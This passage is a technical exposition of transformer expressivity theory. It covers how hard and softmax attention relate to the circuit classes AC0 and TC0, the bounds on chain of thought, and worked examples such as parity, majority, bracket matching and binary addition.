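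If several processors may write to the same memory cell in the same step, N processors can compute AND in a constant number of steps. One processor sets a result cell to 1. Then every processor whose input bit is 0 writes a 0 to that cell in the same step. The cell now holds the AND of the bits. The model needs a rule for conflicting writes, and one rule that Blelloch and Maggs list is that the processor with the lowest number wins. For AND the rule doesn't matter, as with ties in hard attention, because all the competing processors write the same value.

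If only one processor may write to a memory cell at a time, computing the AND of N bits needs a number of steps proportional to log N, however many processors there are and whatever instructions they can carry out. Combining bits in pairs takes log<sub>2</sub> N steps, and the best known method takes about 0.72 log<sub>2</sub> N, or roughly 7 steps instead of 10 for 1,024 bits. To compute AND in constant time, the machine therefore needs a way to combine the results of many processors in one step. Attention gives a transformer something similar.

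Even if simultaneous writing is allowed, parity takes at least on the order of log N / log log N steps with a number of processors polynomial in N. AND and parity take the same time on a Turing machine, but parity is harder than AND on this parallel machine, as it is for transformers with hard attention.

Some language models write many tokens in one pass, so their number of passes can match parallel time. Masked diffusion models, for example, start with blanks and fill in several at once. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) proves that such a model can simulate T steps of a parallel random-access machine in a number of passes proportional to T. The model still has to write eight symbols for each processor at each step, so with 1,000 processors, each parallel step requires 8,000 symbols but only a constant number of passes.

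### Is the cost only hidden?

A transformer does far more work than a Turing machine to compute AND. The attention head still has to use all N bits, because the adversary argument applies to any method that computes AND correctly for every input. The last position needs only N scores, but in an ordinary pass every position scores all the positions up to its own. For 1,024 bits, that is 524,800 scores per head, compared with about 1,024 steps for the Turing machine.

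A transformer can compute all these scores at the same time, however, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the work. The argument from Turing steps to tokens still fails, because the user has to wait for each token. A chain of thought wouldn't reduce the work either. If the model scanned the 1,024 bits with one token for each, the sequence would grow to 2,048 tokens and each head would compute about 2.1 million scores, four times as many as without the chain. The model would also run about 1,024 more passes, one after another.

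The objection is stronger when the hardware has too few processors. A very long input may need more comparisons than a chip can do at once, and then the extra work does take more time.

### Random access and loops

Turing-machine time is also an overestimate for algorithms that a transformer does carry out step by step. An ordinary computer can fetch any item from memory in about one step, whereas a Turing machine has to move its head there cell by cell. Theorists model the ordinary computer as a Word RAM, whose memory consists of words of about log N bits. A Turing machine can take on the order of t² steps to simulate t Word RAM instructions, so a chain of thought that imitates the Turing machine would need about t² tokens.

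But attention can fetch a token from anywhere in the sequence. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses this to simulate a Word RAM directly with about t log²(N + t) tokens, or t log(N + t) if the program doesn't multiply or divide. If t is a million and N is no larger, log²(N + t) is roughly 400, so ignoring constant factors, the direct simulation takes about 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. Sorting n items, for example, takes about n log n steps on a Word RAM, but a single-tape Turing machine provably needs at least on the order of n²/log n.

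Each of the three constructions differs somewhat from a standard transformer of fixed size. One grows in width like log² of the length, one passes vectors instead of tokens from step to step, and one adds a recurrent layer. The constructions therefore don't prove the saving for every transformer.

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers L times before it writes each token, so it can even write fewer tokens than it takes sequential steps. In the construction by Zhou and Lu, each token covers L consecutive steps of a machine that simulates the Turing machine, so the chain is L times shorter than without the loop. The computation is still just as sequential, because the model has to run the block L times for each token. The proof also assumes that the model's stored keys and values have the right contents at the start, and it doesn't count the computation needed to put them there.

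### What does carry over

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a bound in the other direction. Let TIME(t) be the problems that some Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to t, and let CoT(t) be the problems that some transformer solves with t tokens of chain of thought. Then, for t at most polynomial in N,

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t)\subseteq\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2+N^2),$$

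where the tilde means that we ignore factors of log N, log² N and so on. The first inclusion is the simulation from before. Statement 2 in the tempting argument would need t in place of t² + N² on the right.

In the proof of the second inclusion, a Turing machine simulates the transformer. The machine keeps the keys and values of all positions on its tapes. For each new position, it computes the attention score for each stored key in turn, multiplies the score by the corresponding value and adds the result to a running sum. There are about N + t positions with at most N + t keys to process for each, so the machine repeats this loop at most (N + t)² ≤ 2(N² + t²) times for each head in each layer. Each repetition takes few steps because the numbers have only about log(N + t) bits. The number of heads and layers is fixed, so it only changes the constant factor.

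A model that answers in a single pass has t = 0, so a Turing machine can compute the same answer in at most about N² steps, times some power of log N. (Kolaitis and Sengupta leave out these logarithmic factors when they state the bound for chains of length N.) The model therefore cannot solve any problem that needs much more than quadratic time on a Turing machine.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that there are such problems within P. In one of them, the input is the description of a Turing machine M followed by padding of any length, and the question is whether M fails to accept this input within N³ steps. We can answer it in polynomial time by running M on the input for N³ steps and reversing the result. But no machine can always answer it correctly within N³ steps on long inputs, because it would be wrong when given its own description with enough padding. If it accepted, it would have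 done so within N³ steps, so the right answer would be no. If it rejected, it would have failed to accept, so the right answer would be yes.

This problem therefore takes more than N³ steps, so no fixed-size transformer with log precision can solve it in one pass. The result doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, even though single-pass transformers with log precision are limited to TC0, which nobody has proved to be smaller than P. The proof doesn't need to separate TC0 from P because TC0 allows circuits of any polynomial size, such as N<sup>10</sup>, while a fixed transformer performs only about N² operations in a pass.

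The bound also gives a weaker but correct version of the argument from Turing-machine time. If a problem needs T steps on a Turing machine and T is much larger than N², a chain of thought needs at least about √T tokens, up to logarithmic factors. The problem above needs more than N³ steps, so its chain must have at least about N<sup>1.5</sup> tokens, which is a million for an input of length 10,000. For AND, T is only N, so the bound does not show that a chain of thought is needed.

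The bound holds for both softmax and averaging hard attention, but it assumes that the weights are the same for every input length and that the position vectors can be computed quickly. If theorists allow a different transformer for each length, as Amiri and colleagues do, the argument fails, because the time hierarchy theorem is about a single machine for all lengths. The bound also assumes log precision, since with unlimited precision a single multiplication could take any amount of time. N includes any filler tokens, which have no content and only add positions to compute on. If the user pads the input to N² tokens, the limit rises to about N⁴.

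The theorem is also hard to apply to everyday problems, because it is very hard to prove that a natural problem in P needs more than quadratic time. Merrill and Sabharwal give parsing as an example. Transformers with a chain of thought of length N, and so also those without one, can recognise every context-free language (the kind that simple grammars define) only if a Turing machine can do so in roughly quadratic time. The fastest algorithms they knew of were slower, but nobody had proved that faster ones are impossible. A Turing machine can compute parity and the net effect of N shuffles in about N steps, so the quadratic bound does not rule out either problem for transformers.

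## What a pass can compute by selecting: hard attention and AC0

AND is easy for hard attention because a single 0 makes the answer 0, and one head can find it. The same method works for any question of the form "is there a position such that ...?", for example whether a text contains a semicolon. Several layers of such heads can answer much more complicated questions, and theorists know exactly which ones for some versions of the model.

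### Combining selections

Under a causal mask, a head can also find the most recent position with some property if positions with the property score 1, all others score 0, and ties go to the rightmost position. If ties go to the leftmost position, it finds the first one instead. If no position has the property, the head reads an irrelevant position, so the value it copies must include whether the property holds there. The feed-forward part can then give a default answer when the property is absent. It can also combine facts about a position with AND, OR and NOT, and heads in the next layer can search for positions where the combination is true.

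Consider the rule "every a is later followed by a b" on the string abcac. The direct method takes two layers and lets positions look ahead:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | c |
| Layer 1, attention: is there a b further right? | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Layer 1, feed-forward: is this an a with no later b? | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Layer 2, attention: is there a "yes" in the row above? | | | | | yes, so reject |

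A causal mask rules out this method, because position 1 cannot attend to the b at position 2. But the last position can use a single head to search backwards for the nearest token that is an a or a b. Here it finds the a at position 4, which has no b after it, so the string breaks the rule. If it had found a b, every a would have come before that b and the string would pass. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved that looking back is enough for every yes-or-no problem that their model can solve by looking both ways, as long as the answer comes from the last position.

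They also show how to look up the latest value stored under a name. In the string a3b2b1a2, each letter is a name and the digit after it is its new value. In the first layer, every digit copies the letter just before it. In the second layer, every digit finds the nearest earlier digit with the same letter. The final 2 follows an a, so it finds the 3, the previous value of a.

### Why hard attention stays inside AC0

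A transformer with hard attention cannot solve any problem outside AC0, the constant-depth circuit class that contains AND. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved this in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* by turning the transformer into a circuit for each input length. The proof works for any position vectors, even if the attention scores and feed-forward parts are arbitrary functions.

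The proof starts by limiting how much information a position can hold. Before the first layer, a position's vector depends only on its token, its position and N. For a string of 1,000 bits, 22 binary digits are enough to record all three. A head copies one vector from the previous layer, so with H heads a position's new vector depends on H + 1 old ones, including its own, and each layer multiplies the number of digits by H + 1. With one head per layer, the 22 digits become 44 after one layer and 88 after two. For a string of a million bits, the numbers are 42, 84 and 168. In a model of fixed size, the number of digits never exceeds a constant times log N.

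A circuit can compute any function of so few digits by brute force, with one AND gate for each input pattern on which the answer is 1 and an OR gate that combines their outputs. There are N<sup>c</sup> patterns of c log<sub>2</sub> N digits, so the number of gates is polynomial in N, though it may be huge. The depth is only three, including the NOT gates.

The circuit must also reproduce the selection. For each position, it compares all pairs of attention scores at once. AND gates then pick out the position with the highest score, or the leftmost such position if there is a tie. Another level of AND gates blocks the vectors of every other position, and OR gates pass the selected vector on. The steps in the proof add up to 11 levels of gates per transformer layer, however long the input is.

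The argument shows that transformers with unique hard attention cannot compute parity, majority or other counting problems, which Furst, Saxe and Sipser had already proved to lie outside AC0. It fails for averaging hard attention, because an average over an arbitrary set of positions can take too many values to write in O(log N) digits.

### Without position vectors: order but no counting

AC0 is only an upper limit. Yang and colleagues found that causal models with hard attention and no position vectors recognise exactly the *star-free languages*. A language here is a set of strings, and recognising it means accepting those strings and no others. A language is star-free if we can build it from single symbols by joining strings end to end and taking unions and complements ("all strings except these"), without an operation for unlimited repetition.

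Some repeating patterns are still star-free. The set containing the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free because it consists of exactly the strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. But the set of even-length strings of a's is not star-free, because recognising it requires tracking whether the number of a's is even or odd.

The star-free languages are also those that we can define in first-order logic with order. Its formulas may say that a position holds a certain symbol or that one position comes before another, and may combine such statements with "and", "or", "not", "there is a position" and "for every position". The rule from the example is

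$$\forall x\,\bigl(a(x)\rightarrow \exists y\,(x<y\ \wedge\ b(y))\bigr),$$

which reads: for every position x, if x holds an a, then there is a later position y that holds a b.

Yang and colleagues prove the match using temporal logic, which describes a string by stating what is true at each position. A typical statement is "there have been only c's *since* the last b". A head can check this by finding the nearest earlier token that is not a c and testing whether that token is a b. Every star-free language can be described with such statements, and each level of nesting in the description takes one attention layer.

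The proof of the other direction relies on the fact that a hard-attention head copies a single vector rather than blending several. Without position vectors, only finitely many different vectors can enter the first layer, so only finitely many can leave it, and the same holds for every later layer. Each vector can therefore be represented by a fixed list of yes-or-no facts about its position, which temporal logic can express.

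The result requires a strict mask, which stops a position from attending to itself. With the ordinary causal mask and no position vectors, the model cannot distinguish a symbol from two copies of it in a row, so it cannot tell ab from aab. Adding a layer always increases what the model can compute. For example, with k layers, a causal model that breaks ties to the right can check whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains k a's in a row, ignoring the c's. It cannot do this with k − 1 layers, however many heads it has.

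### With position vectors: facts about where a token is

Position vectors let the model use facts such as "this position is even". The model can then determine at the last position whether the length is even, which no star-free method can do. Yang and colleagues proved that if the position vectors consist of sines and cosines that repeat after a whole number of positions, the model recognises exactly the languages in AC0 that a machine with finite memory can recognise (the *regular* ones). The original transformer also used sines and cosines, but ones that never repeat exactly.

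In *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) allow more general position vectors and use no mask. Their model can recognise every language definable in first-order logic with *unary numerical predicates*. Such a predicate is any yes-or-no property of a single position that may also depend on N. For example, a formula can use the property "is the last position of the first half" to define the strings of some a's followed by equally many b's, which no machine with a fixed memory can recognise at every length. The formula requires that this position exists and holds an a, that every earlier position holds an a, and that every later position holds a b.

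This result assumes numbers with unlimited precision. To find the nearest position to the right, the construction uses angles whose spacing halves with each position. The gaps between scores shrink roughly fourfold per position, so the number of bits needed grows in proportion to N, far more than log precision allows.

Hao and colleagues solve another non-regular problem, recognising palindromes. In the first layer, each position compares its symbol with the one at the mirror-image position. On abcca, the symbols at positions 2 and 4 differ, so both positions record a mismatch. In the second layer, the last position checks for mismatches and rejects the string because there is one. This layer is the AND head again, applied to the results of the comparisons.

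Even with arbitrary position vectors, hard-attention transformers cannot solve some problems in AC0. Barceló and colleagues show this using a problem called approximate majority. A known family of AC0 circuits accepts every string in which at least two thirds of the bits are 1 and rejects every string in which at most one third are. On other strings, the circuits may answer either way. No hard-attention transformer matches these circuits on every string.

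The reason is a theorem by Hahn. For any hard-attention transformer and long enough inputs, we can fix a tenth of the bits so that the output depends on only c of the rest, where c does not grow with N. If we fix those c bits too, the output is fixed, even though nearly nine tenths of the bits are still free. But a correct transformer would have to accept when the free bits are all 1 and reject when they are all 0, which is a contradiction.

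First-order logic describes all of AC0 if it can use arbitrary numerical relations between positions, such as "y is twice x", as well as properties of single positions. Barceló and colleagues left open whether hard attention can recognise any languages beyond those definable with single-position properties. Yang and colleagues showed that it cannot if the model has a strict mask and its position vectors take only finitely many values across all lengths.

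### Addition: finding where a carry starts

When we add two binary numbers, we can work out all the carries at once, even though a carry can travel from the last digit to the first. Chip designers call this method carry look-ahead. If both digits in a column are 1, the column sends a carry to the left whatever comes in. If both are 0, it never does. If the digits differ, it passes on whatever carry it receives. The carry into a column therefore depends only on the nearest column to its right with two equal digits. It is 1 if those digits are 1s, and 0 if they are 0s or if there is no such column.

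For 11 + 6, the carries are as follows:

| Column | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 in binary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 in binary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest column to the right with equal digits | 2 | 2 | 2 | none | none |
| Carry in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (17) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three carries on the left all come from the column for 2, and a pass can compute each carry without first computing the one next to it. Each digit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of the three bits above it (two digits and a carry) are 1. This is the parity of only three bits, so a small feed-forward network can compute it.

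As a circuit, the method has constant depth. Let a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> be the digits in column i, numbered from the right. The carry into column i is

$$c_i=\bigvee_{j<i}\Bigl(a_j\wedge b_j\wedge\bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k\vee b_k)\Bigr),$$

that is, some column j to the right has two 1s, and every column in between has at least one.

One head could find every carry without position vectors if each token held both digits of a column, starting from the right. Usually one number follows the other, so the model also has to match digits that are far apart, which requires position vectors. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) accordingly classifies binary addition as in AC0 but not star-free. In experiments in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), transformers handled integer addition adequately even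 at low precision, but lower precision made them much worse at multiplication and at adding many numbers.

### Brackets nested to a fixed depth

Checking that brackets match seems to need a counter or a stack, but a few selections are enough if the nesting never goes deeper than a fixed limit. Yang and colleagues give a method for a depth of two. On the string (()()) it works like this:

1. Each bracket looks at its neighbours. Positions 2 and 3 form a pair, and so do positions 4 and 5, so the model marks these four as matched.
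2. Each remaining bracket looks for the nearest unmarked bracket, to the right if it is an opening bracket and to the left if it is a closing one. Positions 1 and 6 find each other.
3. The last position searches for a bracket without a partner. There is none, so the model accepts.

The string ((())) is three deep, and the first step marks only positions 3 and 4. In the second step, the bracket at position 1 attends to its right, to another opening bracket at position 2. The model therefore correctly rejects the string, because the depth limit is two. The method extends to any fixed depth and to several types of bracket.

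Bracket matching with no limit on depth is outside AC0. Hao and colleagues prove this by showing that a circuit for bracket matching could also check whether two counts are equal, which no AC0 circuit can do. They take any string of N brackets and add N opening brackets before it and N closing brackets after it. The depth then never falls below zero, so the whole string is balanced exactly when the original has as many opening as closing brackets.

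### Softmax with a fixed number of bits

Softmax attention averages over positions, but Li and colleagues proved that this does not let it count and so escape AC0 if the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows. Earlier proofs, which placed it in the larger class TC0, assumed that the model adds all the terms exactly and rounds only at the end. Li and colleagues round after every addition, which is closer to what hardware does.

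With this kind of rounding, a running total eventually stops growing. Suppose numbers have three significant binary digits, and we keep adding 1. Once the total reaches 8, the next available number is 10. The sum 9 lies halfway between them, and the proof's rounding rule takes it back to 8, so adding more 1s doesn't change the total.

More generally, rounded addition preserves order. If one total is at least as large as another, it still is after we add the same number to both and round. Repeatedly adding the same number can therefore only move a total in one direction until it stops, so the total can never cycle through several values, as a machine that counts in twos or threes must. AC0 circuits can compute running totals that cannot cycle. The proof assumes that the model adds terms one after another, and Li and colleagues left sums arranged as a tree for later work.

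They also found that constant-precision transformers can solve every problem in AC0, including approximate majority, if the number of entries in each vector may grow polynomially with N, but not all of them if it may grow only like log N. Both results allow a different model for each input length. Very wide vectors are a generous assumption, because a model can then collect the whole input at one position and leave the rest to the feed-forward part, as Altabaa and colleagues note. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that transformers can reach AC0 at smaller widths with added filler tokens.

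A fixed-size softmax model without position vectors can do much less. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) studied such models with fixed precision and a strict mask. These models can express "there is an earlier position such that ...", but in general not "the *nearest* earlier position such that ...". Without position vectors, softmax has no built-in way to favour the latest of several positions with equal scores. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), the direction of tie-breaking also affects what hard-attention models can express.

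By Li and Cotterell's result, the softmax model can recognise a language only if the smallest finite-memory machine for that language never returns to a state after leaving it. This machine reads the string from left to right and uses as few memory states as possible. AND meets the condition, because once the machine has seen a 0 it never goes back to "all 1s so far". The rule "every a is later followed by a b" fails, because the machine switches to "waiting for a b" at an a and back again at the next b. Nested brackets also fail, because the depth keeps returning to earlier values.

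| Problem | Hard attention, no position vectors | Hard attention with position vectors | Fixed-precision softmax, no position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of N bits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every a is later followed by a b | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the length even? | No | Yes | No |
| Sum of two N-digit numbers, one after the other | No | Yes | No |
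| Parity of N bits | No | No | No |

Even AND takes some care at fixed precision, because a head that spreads its weight equally over too many 0s has all its weights rounded to zero and can't detect any of them. Li and Cotterell's solution uses a second layer. In the first layer, the model checks whether each 0 has another 0 before it, and marks the later one if the check succeeds. The check fails once there are too many earlier 0s, so the number of marked positions stays small. A head in the second layer can then detect the marked positions without its weights rounding to zero. If the string has only one 0, no position is marked, but the first layer can detect that 0 directly.

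In Li and Cotterell's experiments, trained transformers were perfectly accurate on longer strings for every language they can recognise according to the theory, and always made some errors on the others. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine ways of encoding positions and also found that small transformers learned bounded nesting at the lengths they were trained on but did not generalise reliably to longer strings. Yang and colleagues cite earlier, more favourable experiments in which adding a start marker let softmax models learn bounded nesting. They explain that the marker lets a head measure what share of the tokens are opening brackets. But like the averaging head for AND, this method needs more precision on longer strings.

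## What a pass can compute by counting: averaging attention and TC0

The simplest example of what averaging adds to selection is majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1. A hard-attention head copies only one position, so it cannot solve majority, but a head that averages can solve it in one layer.

### Majority: compare a share with one half

The averaging head for AND also works for majority. It outputs k/N, where k is the number of 1s, and the model compares this share with ½ instead of 1. On the seven bits 1011001, the head outputs 4/7, which is more than ½, so the answer is yes. If we change the last bit to 0, it outputs 3/7, which is less than ½, so the answer is no.

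With an even number of bits there can be a tie, which should count as a no. The model can handle ties by subtracting slightly more than ½:

$$s=\frac{k}{N}-\frac12-\frac1{4N}.$$

This is positive if more than half of the bits are 1 and negative otherwise. With seven bits, it is 1/28 for four 1s and −3/28 for three. The last position can take the final term from its position vector. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives the same construction with 1/(2N) as the final term. That works for even N, but for odd N it gives 0 when the 1s outnumber the 0s by one. As with AND, the construction also works for softmax attention, and its margin shrinks like 1/N.

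AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. This follows from the theorem that they cannot compute parity. With added constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least k bits are 1, for any k. For example, adding two constant 1s to five bits turns "more than half" into "at least two". With one such gate for each k from 1 to N, a circuit can check whether the number of 1s is exactly 1, 3, 5 and so on, and combine the results with an OR gate. The depth stays constant, so an AC0 circuit for majority would yield one for parity. The same construction shows that parity is in TC0, where majority gates are allowed.

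### Parity: use the count as an address

Parity is harder for an averaging head because the answer alternates between odd and even as the share of 1s rises. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak described a model that solves it by counting the 1s, finding the position whose index equals the count, and checking whether that index is odd.

The method is easiest to follow with averaging hard attention. Take the string 10110, with a start marker at position 0. In the first layer, a head at the last position outputs the share of 1s, k/(N + 1), and the marker's share, 1/(N + 1), as in the averaging construction for AND. Here these are 3/6 and 1/6. In the second layer, the last position uses these two numbers to give each position i the score

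$$s_i=2i\cdot\frac{k}{N+1}-i^2\cdot\frac{1}{N+1}=\frac{k^2-(i-k)^2}{N+1}.$$

Attention can compute this as a dot product, with the key (i, i²) taken from the position vector. The score is highest at i = k.

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 0.83 | 1.33 | **1.50** | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Is i odd? | no | yes | no | **yes** | no | yes |

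The head reads position 3, whose position vector records that the index is odd, so the string has an odd number of 1s. This step does not use the bit at position 3. If the string has no 1s, the head reads the marker at position 0 and the answer is even.

The same weights work at every input length N, and the numbers need only a fixed multiple of log N bits. A transformer with averaging hard attention can therefore compute parity in a single pass, whereas one with unique hard attention needs a chain of thought whose length grows in proportion to N.

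Ordinary softmax attention would spread its weight over several positions in the second step, because the best score leads the next by only 1/(N + 1). Chiang and Cholak's original construction doesn't need to pick out one position. A feed-forward network writes a small number at position k and 0 everywhere else. Two heads then average these numbers, one favouring odd positions and the other even, and the sign of the difference between their averages gives the parity. If the heads give the favoured positions a score of 1 and the others −1, the difference is about 0.04 for the six positions above, but only about 0.0000015 for a thousand.

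That construction gives position i the number i/N, so every position's vector must depend on the total length N, which most positions could not otherwise obtain under a causal mask. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes the dependence on N with three layers, but its model has no causal mask. A two-layer recipe in the *Cookbook* works with a causal mask, but it relies on hard attention and on layer normalisation with ε set to zero. The newest construction, by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, uses four layers of softmax attention without layer normalisation and works with or without the mask. Its position vectors don't depend on N, but they contain entries that grow roughly like N<sup>10</sup>, which is 10<sup>30</sup> for a thousand bits.

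The same paper proves that one layer is never enough for parity. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For parity, every bit matters, so the average sensitivity is N. For majority, a flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied, so the average is about 2.2 for seven bits and 25 for a thousand. In a one-layer model, each term in the softmax sums depends on only one input bit besides the last, so a head's output is a ratio of two simple sums over the bits. The answer then depends on the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials. A theorem by Kane limits the average sensitivity of such functions to √N times some power of log N, which is far below N on long inputs. One layer can reach a sensitivity of order √N, because it can compute majority.

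### Brackets, medians and products

An averaging head can compare two counts directly. If the value is 1 for each *a*, −1 for each *b* and 0 for anything else, the sign of the average shows which letter is more common.

With a second layer, the model can check brackets nested to any depth, as long as there is only one type of bracket. A string is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. Under a causal mask, the head at each position compares the counts for the prefix that ends there. On)( the comparison works out as follows:

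| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |

The totals are equal, but a head in the second layer finds the "yes" at position 3, so the model rejects the string. With two types of bracket, these comparisons are no longer enough, because the string ([)] passes them for each type separately even though its brackets cross.

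A circuit that can count can also find a median. It can compare every pair of numbers in a list at once, then count, for each number, how many others are smaller. In the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 5, these counts are 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2, so the median is 5, the number with two smaller ones.

Multiplication is also in TC0, because a product is a sum of shifted copies of one factor. In binary, 13 × 11 is 1101 + 11010 + 1101000 = 10001111, or 143. Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers produces up to N shifted copies, so the circuit must add up to N numbers in constant depth.

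For example, to add 100 long decimal numbers, we can cut the columns into blocks of two and add up each block separately. The 100 two-digit pieces in a block sum to at most 9,900, which has four digits, so each sum spills over only into the next block to the left. The sums of every other block therefore don't overlap, so we can join them into one long number and join the remaining sums into a second. Carry look-ahead then adds those two numbers in constant depth.

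In binary, the blocks are about log<sub>2</sub> N columns wide, and each block sum is less than N². The circuit can test a block sum against every value up to N² at once, using one majority gate with added constants for each value. A digit worth 8, for example, connects to each gate eight times. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lists other arithmetic that TC0 circuits can do, including division and the product of N numbers.

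AC0 circuits cannot multiply, because multiplication can be used to count. If we read 10110 as a decimal number and multiply it by 11111, the result is 112332210, and its middle digit is 3, the number of 1s in 10110. In binary we would leave gaps between the bits so that carries don't interfere. An AC0 circuit that could multiply could therefore compute parity, which no AC0 circuit can do.

### Why one pass stays inside TC0

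Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with log precision cannot solve any problem outside TC0 in a single pass. As in the proof for hard attention, we can turn the transformer into a circuit layer by layer. We only need to check that TC0 circuits can do the arithmetic.

Most operations in a layer combine a fixed number of values. These include the dot product of a query and a key, the exponential, the product of a weight and a value, the final division and the whole feed-forward part. At log precision, the inputs to each operation have O(log N) bits in total, so the circuit can again compute the result by brute force. It has a separate subcircuit for each position or pair of positions, and these all run in parallel.

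The exception is the sum over positions in the softmax formula, which can again require adding N numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta identify this as the step that requires majority gates. Each transformer layer thus becomes a constant number of circuit levels. If a layer took 30 levels, a model with 100 layers would take 3,000, whether the input had a thousand tokens or a million.

The argument hardly depends on the details of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. A follow-up paper, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), restates the limit in logic by showing that first-order logic can describe everything a log-precision transformer computes in one pass if we add the phrase "for more than half of the positions" to it.

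He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that any constant number of passes is still a circuit of constant depth. A chain of thought can therefore take the model beyond TC0 only if its length grows with the input.

Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1 or P, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out many natural problems. For example, nobody knows whether TC0 circuits can evaluate a tree of three-way majority votes, where each result is an input to a vote in the next round. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) shows that this problem is in NC1.

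### Which assumptions matter

Chiang showed that transformers stay inside TC0 even with numbers far more precise than log precision allows. With averaging hard attention, rational weights and no layer normalisation, the model can even use exact fractions. Adding N fractions can make them about N times as long, so after L layers they have on the order of N<sup>L</sup> times as many bits as the position vectors. This growth is large but still polynomial, because L is fixed.

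For softmax attention, Chiang allows polynomially many bits. The circuit computes exponentials from a power series, because brute force would need too many gates at that precision. The result also covers softmax transformers that use exact real numbers, unless their output comes closer to zero than 1/2<sup>p(N)</sup> for every polynomial p. The margins in the constructions for majority and parity are small, but much larger than that.

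Reducing the precision makes more difference. If the number of bits is constant and the model rounds after every addition, softmax attention drops to AC0, as Li and colleagues proved. If the model adds exactly and rounds only the result, it can still count, but the mask then matters. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that fixed-precision transformers without a mask cannot recognise the strings of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, although this problem is in TC0. With a causal mask, the model can recognise them by comparing the two counts and checking that no 0 comes after a 1.

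TC0 is an upper limit, and a particular transformer may not reach it. Li and colleagues proved that log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the number of entries in each vector may grow polynomially with N. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the limit essentially tight for this reason. But the proof, like that of the similar result for AC0, relies on very wide vectors and a different model for each length. A model of fixed size probably falls short, because it performs only about N² operations in a pass and TC0 circuits can be much larger. So a fixed transformer may not be able to compute medians and products at every length, even though both are in TC0.

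Merrill and Sabharwal found a more practical way for transformers to use this power. They constructed a transformer that evaluates constant-depth threshold circuits written in its input, though a circuit might be much longer than the data it works on. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that filler tokens can also bring constant-width models up to TC0.

### C-RASP: programs that count

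To find out what a fixed-size model can do, theorists also need a way to describe computations that guarantees a transformer can carry them out. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced a small programming language for this called C-RASP ("counting RASP", after an earlier language for describing transformers). A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and whole numbers at every position. It can add and compare numbers and combine truth values with AND, OR and NOT. It can use information from other positions only by counting how many positions so far have a given property.

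The test for balanced brackets is a short program. Writing #[P] for the number of positions so far where P is true, the program accepts if the following holds at the last position:

$$\#[\,\texttt{(}\,]=\#[\,\texttt{)}\,]\;\wedge\;\#\bigl[\,\#[\,\texttt{(}\,]<\#[\,\texttt{)}\,]\,\bigr]=0.$$

The second part counts the prefixes that have too many closing brackets. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) gives C-RASP programs for many other problems. One recognises strings of a's followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's, a pattern that context-free grammars cannot describe.

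Each count becomes an attention head with equal scores. At position i the head outputs the count divided by i, but as Altabaa and colleagues note, such fractions are enough to compare counts. Every C-RASP program therefore describes a softmax transformer with a causal mask. C-RASP can do less than TC0, and it neither contains AC0 nor lies inside it:

| Problem | AC0 | C-RASP | TC0 |
|---|---|---|---|
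| AND | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brackets of one type, any depth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brackets of two types, any depth | No | No | Yes |
| Adding two binary numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parity | No | No | Yes |

A C-RASP program cannot compute parity because it can only average over the positions so far. The second layer of the parity construction singles out position k, which a C-RASP program cannot do.

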